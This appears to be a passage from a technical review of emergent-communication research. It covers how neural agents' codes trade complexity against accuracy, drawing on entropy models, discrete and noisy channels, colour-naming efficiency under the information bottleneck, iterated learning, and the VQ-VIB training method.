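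One could test the coordination account by making coordination easier. *Enabling Self-Play in Emergent Language Games via Agent-Internal Vector Quantization* (2025) describes agents that train by sending messages to themselves, using a learned list of discrete symbols, before playing with a partner. These agents later aligned their symbols more consistently and succeeded more often. If the difficulty of agreeing with a partner keeps codes simple, codes that develop in self-play should exceed the minimum by more.

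### Symbols that reinforce themselves

Entropy can also fall when there is nothing to coordinate. *Mathematically Modeling the Lexicon Entropy of Emergent Language* (Boldt and Mortensen, 2022) proposes a model in which using a symbol makes it more likely to be used again. Each of S symbols starts with a weight of 1/S. At every step, the model draws β symbols with probabilities proportional to their weights and adds α/β to a symbol's weight each time it is drawn. With four symbols, α = 1 and β = 1, the first draw raises one symbol's probability from 0.25 to 0.625, and the entropy falls from 2 bits to 1.55. With a larger β, each step spreads the same total increase over several draws, so the weights stay more even and entropy stays higher.

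Boldt and Mortensen matched these quantities to settings of real training. The number of steps corresponds to training time, α to the learning rate, and β to both the temperature and the number of rounds between updates. They checked whether each setting raised or lowered entropy as the model predicts. Across four environments with five settings each, the direction matched the prediction in all 20 cases, although five of the correlations were weak (below 0.2 in magnitude).

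One of the four environments had no task, and the agents got a reward of 1 whatever they did. Entropy still fell with training time (rank correlation −0.81) and rose with temperature (correlation 0.58). By itself, then, a fall in entropy during training is not evidence of a coordination cost, and higher entropy at higher temperatures is not evidence about communication.

However, the model cannot explain why message entropy followed the number of hidden bits, the main result of 2020, because it contains no task and therefore no minimum entropy. The two explanations may each cover part of the process. Self-reinforcement would lower entropy in any run, and the reward would keep it from falling below what the task needs. In one environment, where the receiver had to reproduce a number between −1 and 1, entropy fell and then rose again with longer training. Boldt and Mortensen suggest that useful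 new symbols may be easier to learn in that game.

### Temperature, memorising and altered images

In both 2020 games, training at a lower temperature lowered message entropy. Kharitonov and colleagues tested every pair with single discrete symbols, so the difference must have arisen during training. They concluded that a more discrete channel puts more pressure on agents to lower entropy. They compared the effect to the information bottleneck, the trade-off between keeping few bits about an input and keeping the bits that matter for some target. Earlier work had found that networks trained with an explicit penalty on information better resisted overfitting and deliberately misleading inputs. Kharitonov and colleagues looked for the same benefits in agents trained without such a penalty.

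They first trained agents on the image game with ten classes, but replaced the correct labels with random ones. Random labels have no connection with the images, so agents can get more than about a tenth of them right only by memorising individual images. In another version, only half of the labels were random. The comparison included two continuous channels without noise. The linear channel connected the sender directly to the receiver, and the softmax channel used the Gumbel-Softmax formula without the random numbers.

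| Channel in training | Training accuracy, all labels random | Outcome with half the labels random |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Nearly 1 within 150 epochs | Memorised random labels, test accuracy fell |
| Softmax | Nearly 1 within 150 epochs | Memorised random labels, test accuracy fell |
| Gumbel-Softmax, temperature 10 | 0.8 within 200 epochs | Memorised random labels, test accuracy fell |
| Gumbel-Softmax, temperature 1 | Well below 0.2 after 200 epochs | Did not memorise them, test accuracy stayed high |

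When half the labels were random, all four kinds of agents at first learned the correct labels and reached a test accuracy of about 0.97, but only those trained at temperature 1 kept that accuracy.

The researchers' explanation is that memorising thousands of labels requires both networks' capacity, and that the receiver can help only if it gets a lot of detail about each image. They tested this by adding a layer of 400 units either to the sender, just before the channel, or to the receiver, just after it. The extra layer should help only in the sender if a nearly discrete channel blocks the detail, but its position should not matter much if the channel lets the detail through. The results matched both predictions, with the two training curves close together at temperature 10 and further apart at temperature 1, where the channel is closer to discrete.

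The extra-layer test is good evidence that the channel limits what the receiver can learn, but this limit does not fully explain the slow learning at temperature 1. A random label takes as many bits to transmit as a correct one (log₂ 10, or 3.32), so the sender could in principle memorise the labels by itself and pass them on. Part of the reason it did not may be that noisy gradients make memorising slow. Accuracy at temperature 1 began to improve only after 150 epochs and the experiment ended at 200, so it is unclear how far accuracy would have risen.

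The other test used adversarial images, which an attacker alters slightly to cause errors. The attack makes each pixel lighter or darker, whichever would increase the loss, and changes every pixel by the same small amount. Agents trained at temperature 0.1 lost less accuracy than agents trained at 1 or 10 and agents with continuous channels.

Such results can be misleading, because a defence may only hide the gradient that the attacker needs. To test whether the channel's randomness was hiding it, Kharitonov and colleagues replaced the channel after training with a softmax of the same temperature, which uses no random numbers. The results were virtually the same. A softmax at temperature 0.1 can still hide the gradient, because its output barely changes over most of its range, and this one-step attack cannot rule that out. But agents trained with a softmax at 0.1 were no more robust than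 those trained with a softmax at higher temperatures, so a low temperature was not enough by itself to make agents more robust.

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Discrete Messages Improve Communication Efficiency among Isolated Intelligent Agents*, found that agents that had seen different data communicated best with sequences of discrete symbols. However, these sequences did not consistently outperform variational autoencoders, which use continuous messages but are trained with noise and a penalty on information.

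### Discreteness without noise

Gumbel-Softmax makes it hard to tell whether discreteness or noise produces these effects. It adds noise of the same size at every temperature. At a high temperature, the receiver sees 1,024 weights, and the noise changes each of them a little. At a low temperature, it sees, in effect, only which symbol won, and the noise can turn one symbol into another. The sender then has to make one symbol much more probable than all the others to get a message through reliably. Lowering the temperature therefore makes the channel more discrete and the noise more damaging. The softmax channel had no noise and gave no protection against memorising, and Kharitonov and colleagues described the noise as instrumental. Their experiments did not include a channel that is discrete but has no noise.

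In *Emergent Quantized Communication*, Carmeli, Meir and Belinkov (2022) built a sender that produces a list of numbers between 0 and 1 and rounds each to one of a few levels, which serve as the vocabulary. Rounding has no useful derivative, so during backpropagation they treat it as if it left the number unchanged. They also tried training with unrounded numbers and rounding only in tests, which was about as accurate. With ten levels and a hundred numbers, the sender has 10¹⁰⁰ possible messages, enough to carry 332 bits.

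In one of their games, the sender reads a customer's question to a bank and the receiver has to pick its category out of 77. If the categories are equally common, 6.27 bits are enough. The table gives results for 1,042 test questions. The third column is the logarithm of the number of different messages, which is the highest entropy the sample could have.

| Channel | Different messages | Ceiling on entropy, bits | Accuracy |
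|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel-Softmax, one symbol | 20 | 4.3 | 0.26 |
| Gumbel-Softmax, sequence | 125 | 7.0 | 0.46 |
| Rounded, 100 numbers with ten levels | 1,042 | 10.0 | 0.93 |
| Rounded, 10 numbers with two levels | 200 | 7.6 | 0.91 |

With a hundred numbers, the sender gave every question its own message. The messages in the sample therefore had an entropy of 10.0 bits, at least 3.8 more than the task requires, which shows that a discrete code need not come close to the minimum. With only ten binary digits, the number of messages fell to 200 and accuracy dropped by about one percentage point. Most of the extra messages had therefore been unnecessary, but the agents used them when the channel had room. The looser fit that Kharitonov and colleagues found for sequences is consistent with this. The experiment does not fully separate the effects of noise and room, because the channel with a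 hundred numbers differed from a single Gumbel-Softmax symbol in both.

The agents in the first row of the table sent less than the task requires. With 20 messages and 77 equally common categories, a receiver can be right at most 20 times in 77, or 26% of the time, and these agents reached almost exactly that. Kharitonov and colleagues would have excluded such a pair as unsuccessful. Training with Gumbel-Softmax can therefore produce codes below the minimum complexity as well as just above it, and an analysis of successful runs alone will miss those below it.

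Researchers still use all of these channels. *CtD* (2026), a study of compositional codes, lists continuous, Gumbel-Softmax and quantised messages as options and leaves out reinforcement learning because it performs worse in referential games.

### Channels that corrupt messages

Some researchers deliberately add noise to messages to find out how a code adapts. *Towards Human-Agent Communication via the Information Bottleneck Principle* treats adding noise and making messages discrete as two ways of limiting complexity. Noise can also change how a code is organised without changing its entropy.

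Kuciński, Kołodziej and colleagues (2021), in *Catalytic Role Of Noise And Necessity Of Inductive Biases*, studied a channel that replaces each symbol with a different one with probability ε. Suppose agents use two-symbol messages for the nine coloured shapes from earlier, and the channel changes one symbol. If the code is compositional, the receiver gets one attribute wrong. If the code is arbitrary, the changed message may stand for any of the other eight objects. Four of these differ from the right object in one attribute and four in both, so an arbitrary code chosen at random gives an average of 1.5 wrong attributes. The compositional codes therefore lead to fewer wrong attributes on average, although all of these codes have the same entropy, 3.17 bits.

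Kuciński and colleagues proved a general version of this. Suppose each message has as many symbols as an object has attributes, the vocabulary has as many symbols as each attribute has values, and every object has a different message. If the penalty grows with the number of wrong attributes, and ε is below (V − 1)/V for a vocabulary of V symbols, then the compositional codes are exactly the optimal ones. The proof assumes that the receiver already knows the sender's code.

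In their experiments the receiver had to learn the code. The sender saw images of objects with two attributes of four values each, and sent two symbols from a vocabulary of five. Topographic similarity, which is high when similar objects get similar messages, rose from 0.79 without noise to 0.87 at a noise level of 0.1, then fell at higher levels. Accuracy fell as noise increased. The training objective included a term that encouraged a different message for each combination of attributes, so these results do not show whether noise lowers message entropy. The authors also warn that under other conditions noise might favour error-correcting codes that are not compositional.

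Agents can also protect messages by repeating information. In *Implicit Repair with Reinforcement Learning in Emergent Communication*, Vital, Sardinha and Melo (2025) had agents identify a photograph among many candidates. They randomly hid some of the ten symbols in each message without telling the sender which ones. The agents developed redundant messages, and the receiver could often choose the right photograph after seeing only part of a message. The codes also worked when no symbols were hidden. This redundancy need not raise message entropy, since repeated symbols add no bits. These agents may therefore exceed the minimum number of symbols while staying close to the minimum number of bits.

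### Larger games

The minimum is harder to determine in discrimination games because it depends on the distractors. Zhang (2024) argued in *A Combinatorial Approach to Neural Emergent Communication* that most such games need very few symbols. Suppose photographs come from 10,000 equally common categories and the receiver sees 127 distractors. The chance that at least one distractor shares the target's category is only 1.3%, so one symbol for the category is nearly always enough.

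To make the game harder, Zhang generated objects with 20 attributes of four values each. For every set of 64 candidates, Zhang computed the smallest number of attribute values that singles out the target. This number was always two in one dataset and always three in another. When two values were enough, allowing messages longer than two symbols still raised accuracy by about 25 percentage points. Zhang concluded that agents tend to provide more information than the minimum. But the sender does not see the distractors and cannot know which two values will be enough in a given round, so some of what looks like excess is information that the receiver needs in other rounds.

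The 2025 search by Boldt and Mortensen covered a much wider range of conditions than the 2020 experiments. In one part, they trained 411 pairs of agents on a discrimination game with randomly chosen settings, including temperatures from 0.1 to 10 and vocabularies of up to 30,000 symbols. Entropy and accuracy rose together, with a correlation of 0.57, but they declined to call this strict minimisation and wrote that more work is needed to support or reject the earlier claims. In their abstract, they say that the study corroborates entropy minimisation, referring mainly to a separate finding that emergent codes tended to have lower entropy than artificial languages generated by fixed rules when both were equally useful as training text for models of human languages.

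The scatter in these results does not refute the 2020 finding, because the main measure was the entropy of single symbols, which does not determine the entropy of whole messages of up to 40 symbols. The number of distractors also varied from 1 to 127, so the minimum information the task required differed between runs.

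## Complexity against accuracy in the naming of colours

In the number game, a receiver is either right or wrong, so one can calculate the fewest bits that success requires. In colour naming, mistakes vary in size. A receiver that gets the word "green" and guesses a slightly different green has made a small mistake, and a more detailed vocabulary would make it smaller. Each level of complexity therefore has its own highest possible accuracy, and there is no single minimum complexity. Linguists have also recorded how people name the same set of colours in more than a hundred languages, so researchers can compare emergent and human languages on the same scale.

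### The information bottleneck for words

Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle*, treated colour naming as a signalling game. The colours are the 330 chips of the World Color Survey, and each chip is a point in CIELAB, a three-dimensional space in which the distance between two colours approximates how different they look to people. A sender that sees chip c is slightly unsure of the exact shade. Its meaning is therefore a probability distribution over the colours u, centred on c:

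$$m_c(u) \propto e^{-\lVert u-c\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}$$

Here σ is a distance at which people can comfortably tell two colours apart. The sender chooses a word for its meaning, possibly with some randomness. An ideal receiver interprets the word as the average of all the meanings it could stand for, weighted by how likely each one is.

In this literature M stands for the sender's meaning (not its message), W for the word and U for the colour. The complexity of a naming system is I(M;W). Since every chip has its own meaning, this is the same quantity as I(x;m) in the earlier games. The accuracy is I(W;U), the number of bits that the word carries about the colour. For an ideal receiver,

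$$I(W;U) = I(M;U) - \mathbb{E}\left[D_{KL}(M\,\|\,\hat{M})\right]$$

where M̂ is the receiver's interpretation. The first term does not depend on the words, so a system becomes more accurate exactly as the receiver's interpretation gets closer to the sender's meaning.

Four equally common shades in a row can show how accuracy differs from complexity. A sender that sees one of the two middle shades gives that shade a probability of 1/2 and each neighbour 1/4. A sender that sees an end shade gives that shade 3/4 and its only neighbour 1/4.

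| Naming system | Complexity, bits | Accuracy, bits |
|---|---|---|
| One word for all four shades | 0 | 0 |
| One word for 1 and 2, another for 3 and 4 | 1 | 0.59 |
| One word for 1 and 4, another for 2 and 3 | 1 | 0.19 |
| A word for each shade | 2 | 0.84 |

Both two-word systems have a complexity of 1 bit, but the one that groups neighbouring shades has about three times the accuracy. Going from two words to four doubles the complexity but adds only a quarter of a bit of accuracy, because the sender is already unsure of the exact shade.

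The information bottleneck objective combines the two quantities, and the best system is the one that makes it smallest:

$$F_\beta = I(M;W) - \beta\, I(W;U)$$

β is the number of bits of complexity that one bit of accuracy is worth. In the example, if each shade always gets the same word, a single word is best for β below 1.68, two words that each cover neighbouring shades are best between 1.68 and 4, and four words are best above 4. The best system changes abruptly at certain values of β. Zaslavsky and colleagues also found such jumps in the colour systems, and call them phase transitions.

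If β is 1 or less, a single word is always best, because a word carries information about the colour only through the sender's meaning, so accuracy can never exceed complexity. As β grows without limit, every chip gets its own word. Plotting the accuracy of the best systems against their complexity for all values of β gives a curve that no naming system can lie above. All systems on the curve are equally efficient under the theory, from one word for all the chips to a separate word for each of the 330.

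### Where human languages lie

For the World Color Survey, speakers of 110 languages of non-industrialised societies named 330 colour chips. Zaslavsky and colleagues added American English and measured the complexity and accuracy of each language's colour naming. All the languages lay close to the curve that marks the greatest accuracy possible at each level of complexity.

To measure how close each language was to the optimum, they subtracted the best possible value of the objective from the language's value and divided the difference by β, using the β that made the result smallest. The average deviation was 0.18 bits. For an older theory, which measures complexity by the number of common colour terms, the average deviation from the optimum was 0.70. The optimal systems also resembled the real ones. On a measure of dissimilarity where 0 means identical, the average was 0.18 for the information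 bottleneck and 0.47 for the older theory.

The calculation depends on an assumption about how often people need to communicate each colour, since a system that is efficient for one set of needs may be inefficient for another. The researchers inferred these needs from the naming data themselves, which could make the languages look more efficient than they are. They therefore held out a fifth of the languages at a time and estimated the needs from the rest. The figures above are from tests on the held-out languages.

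The theory also accounts for the vagueness of colour words. In *Information-theoretic efficiency and semantic variation*, Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018) report that the optimal systems, like human languages, have soft boundaries between categories and often leave large regions of colour without a consistent name.

### Networks that name colours

Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, asked whether neural networks would reach the same region without being trained to. The networks played a discrimination game with one distractor, and success in the game was their only training signal. The sender saw one of the 330 chips and sent one of 1,024 words, enough for each chip to have its own.

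The experimenters varied how similar the distractor could be to the target. They excluded the closest 20% of all pairs of colours at the hardest setting and the closest 80% at the easiest. When they excluded fewer than 20%, the agents failed to learn the game. They trained agents from 20 random starting points at each of seven settings and kept the 60 runs that succeeded in at least 95% of rounds.

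All 60 codes lay near the curve, no further from it than human languages do. Their complexity ranged from 0.84 to 2.8 bits, almost the same range as that of human languages. A separate word for each of the 330 chips would take log₂ 330, or 8.4 bits. Harder games led to somewhat more complex codes, but the trend was gradual, and no two settings differed significantly.

For reasons that remain unexplained, none of the 60 codes had only two words. Two-word systems are also extremely rare in human languages. The agents used at least three words even when the experimenters changed the game so that two would have been enough for perfect success.

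### Stopping short of perfect success

The codes might have been simple because the game required no more complexity. To check this, Chaabouni and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to divide the colours into groups of similar shades, and built artificial codes with one word for each group. With enough groups, these codes succeeded every time. The table compares the simplest artificial code that never failed with the networks with the highest success rate.

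| Closest pairs excluded | Best networks, success | Best networks, bits | Clustering code, bits (100% success) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 95.45% | 2.50 | 5.39 |
| 30% | 96.97% | 2.28 | 4.34 |
| 40% | 95.76% | 2.23 | 4.01 |
| 50% | 98.79% | 2.68 | 3.75 |
| 60% | 96.97% | 2.17 | 3.44 |
| 70% | 97.56% | 2.30 | 3.39 |
| 80% | 98.78% | 2.24 | 3.12 |

At the hardest setting, the best networks failed in about one round in 22. Their codes reached a complexity of only 2.50 bits, less than perfect success requires, even though more complex codes would have earned more reward and their vocabulary was large enough for them.

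The figure of 5.39 bits is only the lowest that clustering achieved, and a better code might need less. It would probably still need far more than 2.50. For perfect success at the hardest setting, all the colours that share a word must lie within the excluded distance of each other. About a fifth of the chips lie within that distance of a typical chip, in a disc whose radius is the excluded distance. A category can only be about half as wide as that disc, so it covers a quarter of the area, or a twentieth of the chips. That makes about 20 words, or 4.3 bits if they are equally common. (This treats the chips as evenly spread over a flat surface, which is only roughly true.)

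In the number game, the codes of successful pairs stayed at or slightly above the minimum, but the experimenters discarded every pair below 99% accuracy. A threshold of 95% admits codes that carry too little information for perfect success. The two results are compatible if networks add complexity only while it brings a noticeable gain. Near the end of training in the colour game, finer distinctions would matter in only a few rounds in a hundred, so the networks had only a weak incentive to learn them. The table compares codes with different success rates, so it does not show that the networks use their bits better than the clustering code.

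### Continuous channels and larger networks

Chaabouni and colleagues then looked for the cause of the low complexity, starting with the channel. They kept the game at the 50% setting and trained some agents with REINFORCE, where messages are always discrete, and others with Gumbel-Softmax at temperatures of 1, 5 and 10.

REINFORCE produced significantly simpler codes than Gumbel-Softmax, and among the Gumbel-Softmax agents, lower temperatures produced simpler codes. At a temperature of 10, the codes were also clearly less efficient. They were more complex than human languages and lay further below the curve. The researchers concluded that discreteness acts as a bottleneck, and suggested the discreteness of human words may be one reason human naming is efficient.

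The REINFORCE result is harder to interpret than the temperature result. The two methods estimate gradients differently, so they differ in more than discreteness. REINFORCE also failed more often, so the experimenters launched 180 runs with it and 60 at each temperature. As in the number game, the codes from successful runs may be simple partly because complex ones rarely succeed. Chaabouni and colleagues attribute the failures to a stronger pressure to reduce complexity.

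They also varied the size of the networks, since small networks might be unable to learn complex codes. The size of the receiver had no significant effect. The size of the sender mattered only when the channel was discrete, and in that case larger senders developed simpler codes. If limited capacity were keeping the codes simple, larger senders should have developed more complex ones. The researchers interpret this to mean that sending information through a discrete channel is difficult, and that a more capable sender uses its extra capacity to find a code that needs fewer bits.

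Chaabouni and colleagues inferred that efficient naming does not depend on constraints specific to human biology. But their networks received the colours as coordinates in CIELAB, a colour space that models human vision. The experiment is good evidence that efficient naming does not need a human brain, but it does not show that networks with a different colour space would develop categories like ours.

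### Efficient systems that no language uses

To test how much closeness to the curve proves, Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier (2023), in *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems*, generated 800 artificial systems with between three and ten words, without any learning or communication. For each word, they picked a random chip as its best example and made the word less likely for colours further from that chip.

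All of these random systems lay close to the curve, and on average they were more efficient than human languages. Yet 38% of them were unlike any language in the survey. Grouping similar colours around arbitrary centres is therefore enough to produce a nearly efficient system. This helps to explain why the networks of Chaabouni and colleagues were as efficient as human languages even though, as the researchers reported, the networks' categories differed somewhat from human ones.

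A colour naming system can be convex but inefficient. A category is convex if every colour that lies between two of its members also belongs to it, and most human colour categories are approximately convex. In *On convexity and efficiency in semantic systems*, Imel and Zaslavsky (2026) generated 971,525 systems in which every category was perfectly convex, and many lay far below the curve. They deliberately searched for inaccurate systems, so the sample shows what is possible rather than what is typical. They also took human systems and shifted every category by the same amount along the range of hues. The shifted systems were still highly convex, but efficiency distinguished them well from the real ones, and adding convexity helped very little.

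Convexity matters to a rival explanation, that languages have the categories they do because those are easy to learn. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) reviews the evidence, including a 2020 experiment in which Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik trained networks on artificial colour systems. The more convex the system, the more accurately the networks named colours absent from their training data. Carlsson and colleagues tested this explanation with systems that divide colours by hue alone, ignoring lightness. These were as convex and as easy to learn as human systems, but not especially efficient. Being easy to learn in a single generation is therefore not enough to distinguish human colour systems from others.

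### Efficiency from reinforcement learning in a pair

Speakers do not solve an optimisation problem when they name a colour, so something else must bring their vocabulary close to the curve. *Towards Human-Like Emergent Communication via Utility, Informativeness, and Complexity* (2025) trains agents on the bottleneck objective itself, but researchers disagree about which ordinary process of learning or use would have the same effect without that objective.

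Kågebäck, Carlsson and colleagues (2020), in *A reinforcement-learning approach to efficient communication*, proposed that two agents rewarded for understanding each other are enough. Their game is a reconstruction game with partial credit. The sender sees a chip with some random noise added to its colour and sends one of up to 50 words. The receiver picks one of the 330 chips, and the reward depends on the distance d between its choice and the original chip:

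$$r = e^{-0.001\,d^2}$$

A perfect answer earns 1, and an answer about 26 units away in CIELAB earns half. The experimenters ran 250 games with ten levels of noise in the colours. More noise led to smaller vocabularies, which ranged from 3 to 11 words. They suggested that the colour vocabularies of human societies might differ partly because colour identifies objects more reliably in some environments than in others.

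The agents' codes lost about as little information as human languages with the same number of words, but their categories resembled human ones much less. On the adjusted Rand index, which is 0 for chance agreement between two maps of the colours and 1 for identical maps, the agents scored between 0.17 and 0.32 against human languages, while human languages with the same number of words scored between 0.45 and 0.72 against each other. At every vocabulary size, clustering the chips by CIELAB distance alone matched human languages better than the agents did, so communication did not make the categories more human than the colour space alone would. The agents had particular trouble reproducing the human distinction between light and dark.

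Kågebäck and colleagues compared codes by their number of words and did not place them on the bottleneck plane. Carlsson and colleagues later placed codes from the same game on that plane and found that many were considerably more complex than any human language in the survey.

### Iterated learning combined with communication

Carlsson and colleagues argued that communication needs a counterweight, and that passing a language from one generation to the next provides it. Each of their generations consists of a new sender and a new receiver, and goes through these steps:

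1. The sender learns from 300 examples of colours and their names produced by the previous sender. The first generation gets random names.
2. The receiver learns from the sender by playing the game of Kågebäck and colleagues, while the sender stays fixed.
3. Both agents play the same game and both adjust to the reward.
4. The sender names 300 randomly drawn colours, and these become the examples for the next generation.

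Because the draws can repeat and there are 330 chips, a new sender never sees the whole system and has to fill the gaps itself. The process ran for up to 250 generations. The experimenters repeated it 100 times for each vocabulary size from three to ten words, and again with 100 words available.

The final codes had a median deviation of 0.07 bits from the optimum, and all of them fell within the human range of complexity, even those that started with 100 words. They also resembled human languages more than the random efficient systems did. The experimenters also started the process from the 302 random systems that were efficient but unlike any human language. Their average dissimilarity to the closest human language fell from 0.38 to 0.25, and they became slightly more efficient.

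Removing either learning or communication made the results worse. With learning alone, the codes were efficient but tended to be too simple, and about 6% of them collapsed into a single word for all colours. With communication alone, they were accurate but often too complex. The comparison is not quite even, since the communication-only agents had one generation and the others had up to 250. Still, both failures are in the direction one would expect, because learners extend the words they know to fill gaps, while a reward for closeness always favours finer distinctions.

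The communication-only agents of Carlsson and colleagues trained with REINFORCE on discrete words, yet their codes became more complex than human ones. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that a discrete channel keeps codes simple. In the experiments of Chaabouni and colleagues, the same method produced the simplest codes. The games probably explain much of the difference. A discrimination game without close distractors doesn't reward agents for telling very similar shades apart, but a reconstruction game with partial credit does. If so, how much a discrete channel limits complexity depends on what the task rewards.

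Three-word systems are the one case in which the optimal system differs clearly from the human ones. The three-word systems that Carlsson and colleagues' agents developed fell into two groups, a larger one that resembled human systems and a smaller one that resembled the optimum. Human languages may therefore have reached a nearly optimal system that is easier to arrive at than the best one. The researchers say they do not know which details of the process are essential, and their agents name colours without any context, which people rarely do.

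Later evidence suggests that some learners depend less on communication. In *Culturally transmitted color categories in LLMs reflect a learning bias* (Imel and Zaslavsky, 2025), language models passed on invented colour words. In each generation, a model saw a small sample of colours with their invented names and then named all 330 chips, with no receiver or reward. The naming systems started out random, and with both Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B they moved towards the curve and towards human-like categories. Llama's systems stayed at low complexity, like those of the networks that only learned, but Gemini's covered the full human range.

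Imel and Zaslavsky take this as a sign that the models have a bias towards efficient compression and do not simply imitate their training data. Because the words were invented, the models could not have copied familiar names, but they had already learned from human descriptions of colour, so their human-like categories may still come partly from human languages.

### Imprecise imitation in a population

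All of these agents learn in pairs or in chains, but a language belongs to a whole community. *Agent-based imitation dynamics can yield efficiently compressed population-level vocabularies* (Imel, Futrell and colleagues, 2026) presents a model without neural networks, in which members of a population copy each other. The model tracks the share of senders who use each word for each state, and the share of receivers who interpret each word in each way.

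When a sender perceives a state, it tends to copy the words other senders use for that state, favouring words that earn higher rewards. Perception is slightly unreliable, so a sender may copy a word that another sender meant for a neighbouring state. Receivers copy interpretations in the same way. As in the colour games, a guess close to the correct state earns a partial reward, and a parameter γ sets how quickly the reward falls with distance.

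Imel and colleagues tested the model with the numbers from 0 to 99 as states, rather than colours, and made 100 words available. They ran 800 simulations with values of γ from nearly zero to 10. The resulting vocabularies lay close to the bottleneck curve for these states. They were far more efficient than scrambled versions of themselves, and also more efficient than those produced by an older model of language evolution. Stricter rewards led to more complex and more accurate vocabularies, with rank correlations of about 0.99.

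Every vocabulary stayed below 4 bits of accuracy, out of a possible 4.61, even when a separate word for each number would have been optimal. The vocabularies also moved further from the curve as the reward became stricter. Imel and colleagues suggest that careless copying blurs the boundaries between words and so keeps complexity down. That would explain both the efficiency and the limit on accuracy, but they offer it as an intuition and did not test it separately.

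The reward also makes the closeness to the curve less surprising. It falls with distance in the same bell shape as the perceptual uncertainty that defines the sender's meanings, so a population that gets more reward will usually become more accurate in the bottleneck sense too. Unexpectedly, though, complexity rises by little more than the accuracy requires.

Of the three proposals, iterated learning combined with communication has the best support for colours, because it alone produced systems that were efficient, within the human range of complexity and similar to real languages. Imitation has the advantage that it describes a population and needs no particular learning algorithm, but it has not yet been tested on the 330 chips and the languages of the World Color Survey.

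## Training agents with an explicit cost on information

In most experiments so far, the training objective did not penalize complex codes, so any limit on complexity came from the channel, the learning process or the need to teach the code to new agents. *Trading off Utility, Informativeness, and Complexity in Emergent Communication* (Tucker, Levy and colleagues, 2022) adds a complexity penalty to the objective. The agents earn reward for succeeding at the task and for letting the receiver reconstruct what the sender saw, and they lose reward for each bit of complexity. Changing the penalty per bit can make the code simpler or more complex without altering the networks, the vocabulary or the game.

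### Two words for the angle of a steering wheel

Utility is the reward on a particular task, and informativeness is how well the receiver can reconstruct what the sender meant, whatever the task. The best code for one can differ from the best code for the other. *Towards Human-Like Emergent Communication via Utility, Informativeness, and Complexity*, a 2025 paper by the same four researchers, gives the example of a passenger who has only two words to tell an inattentive driver the angle of the steering wheel. The driver has to keep the wheel within a certain range around straight ahead.

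If only this task matters, one word should mean "straight" and the other "veering". If the goal is for the driver to guess the angle as closely as possible, each word should cover half of the circle, and the dividing line can run in any direction. The table compares three codes, assuming all angles are equally likely and anything within 20 degrees of straight ahead is acceptable. The error is the root mean square error of the driver's best guess. Without any message, this error would be 104 degrees.

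| Meanings of the two words | Complexity, bits | Error in the angle | Bits about whether the angle is acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight, veering | 0.50 | 87° | 0.50 |
| Front half, back half | 1 | 52° | 0.12 |
| Left half, right half | 1 | 52° | 0 |

The best code for driving straight has half the complexity of the others, but the driver learns little about the angle from it. The left-right code is useless for this task, though it would be ideal for a driver who needed to know which way to turn. With a stricter limit of 2 degrees, the passenger would say "straight" only one time in 90, and the code with the highest utility would convey 0.09 bits.

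### The objective and its weights

Tucker and colleagues train their agents to maximise

$$\lambda_U\,\mathbb{E}[r] - \lambda_I\,\mathbb{E}\left[D_{KL}(M\,\|\,\hat{M})\right] - \lambda_C\, I(x;m)$$

Here r is the reward for the task. As in colour naming, M is the sender's meaning and M̂ is the receiver's reconstruction of it, so the divergence between them is small when messages are informative. The three λs are weights that the experimenters choose.

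Raising λ_U favours the distinctions that the task rewards, even if they are useless for anything else. Raising λ_I favours detail of every kind, and without a penalty on complexity the best code would give each input its own message. Raising λ_C makes inputs share messages, until the sender uses one message for everything. Setting λ_U to zero reduces the formula to the trade-off from colour naming, and setting λ_I to zero leaves a trade-off between complexity and success at one task, as in the straight-veering code.

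### From an input to a codebook vector

Neither the divergence nor the mutual information is practical to compute exactly for large networks. The researchers therefore developed a method called VQ-VIB (vector-quantized variational information bottleneck), which replaces both with quantities that are easy to compute. A round goes like this:

1. The sender network turns the input into the mean and variance of a Gaussian distribution, a bell-shaped cloud in a space of, for example, 2 or 32 dimensions.
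2. The sender draws a point z at random from this cloud.
3. It replaces z with the nearest vector in a codebook of K learned vectors. That vector is the message.
4. A decoder network reconstructs the input from the message, and the receiver uses the message to act.

Backpropagation treats step 3 as if it had left z unchanged, the same trick Carmeli and colleagues used for rounding. Two more terms in the loss pull the point and the codebook vector towards each other, which keeps the approximation reasonable.

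The cost on complexity comes from a chain of two bounds:

$$I(x;m) \le I(x;z) \le \mathbb{E}\left[D_{KL}\big(p(z|x)\,\|\,q(z)\big)\right]$$

The first holds because the message is a function of z. The second is the upper bound on mutual information from earlier, with a standard Gaussian (mean 0 and variance 1 in every direction) as the convenient distribution q. In one dimension, a cloud with mean μ and standard deviation σ costs

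$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma^2\right)$$

nats. The cost is zero if every input produces the standard Gaussian, in which case z says nothing about the input. It grows as the clouds move away from the centre or become narrower. Increasing λ_C therefore pushes the clouds together until they overlap, and inputs whose clouds overlap often end up with the same codebook vector.

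The bound can be loose. Suppose two equally likely inputs have Gaussian clouds centred on −2 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 0.5, and there is one codebook vector on each side. The message carries almost exactly 1 bit, but the bound is 3.34 bits. The method measures informativeness by the squared distance between the input and the decoder's reconstruction. The *Supplementary Material* to the 2022 paper proves that half this distance, plus a constant, is at least as large as the divergence if the sender's uncertainty is Gaussian.

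Since messages are points in a space, similar inputs can have neighbouring messages. In *Towards Human-Agent Communication via the Information Bottleneck Principle*, a 2022 workshop version of the work, distances between messages for colours closely followed the distances between the colours (r² = 0.97). For a one-hot sender, whose symbols are all equally far apart, r² was 0.76.

*Human-Guided Complexity-Controlled Abstractions* (2023) introduced a variant that moves the randomness to the last step: the network computes a point without noise, then draws a codebook vector at random, with nearer vectors more probable. *Information Bottleneck Meets Quantization* (2026) builds on the approach for communication systems that need to preserve what matters for a task rather than reproduce the original signal.

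### Navigation with 9 and 100 signals

In the 2022 navigation game, the sender saw a target on a two-dimensional map and sent a single message at the start. The receiver had to walk to the target without knowing its location. Both agents earned more the closer the receiver was to the target. In one version the target was one of nine fixed points, and in the other it could be anywhere. As the experimenters gradually raised λ_C, senders divided the map into fewer, larger regions, and both complexity and reward fell.

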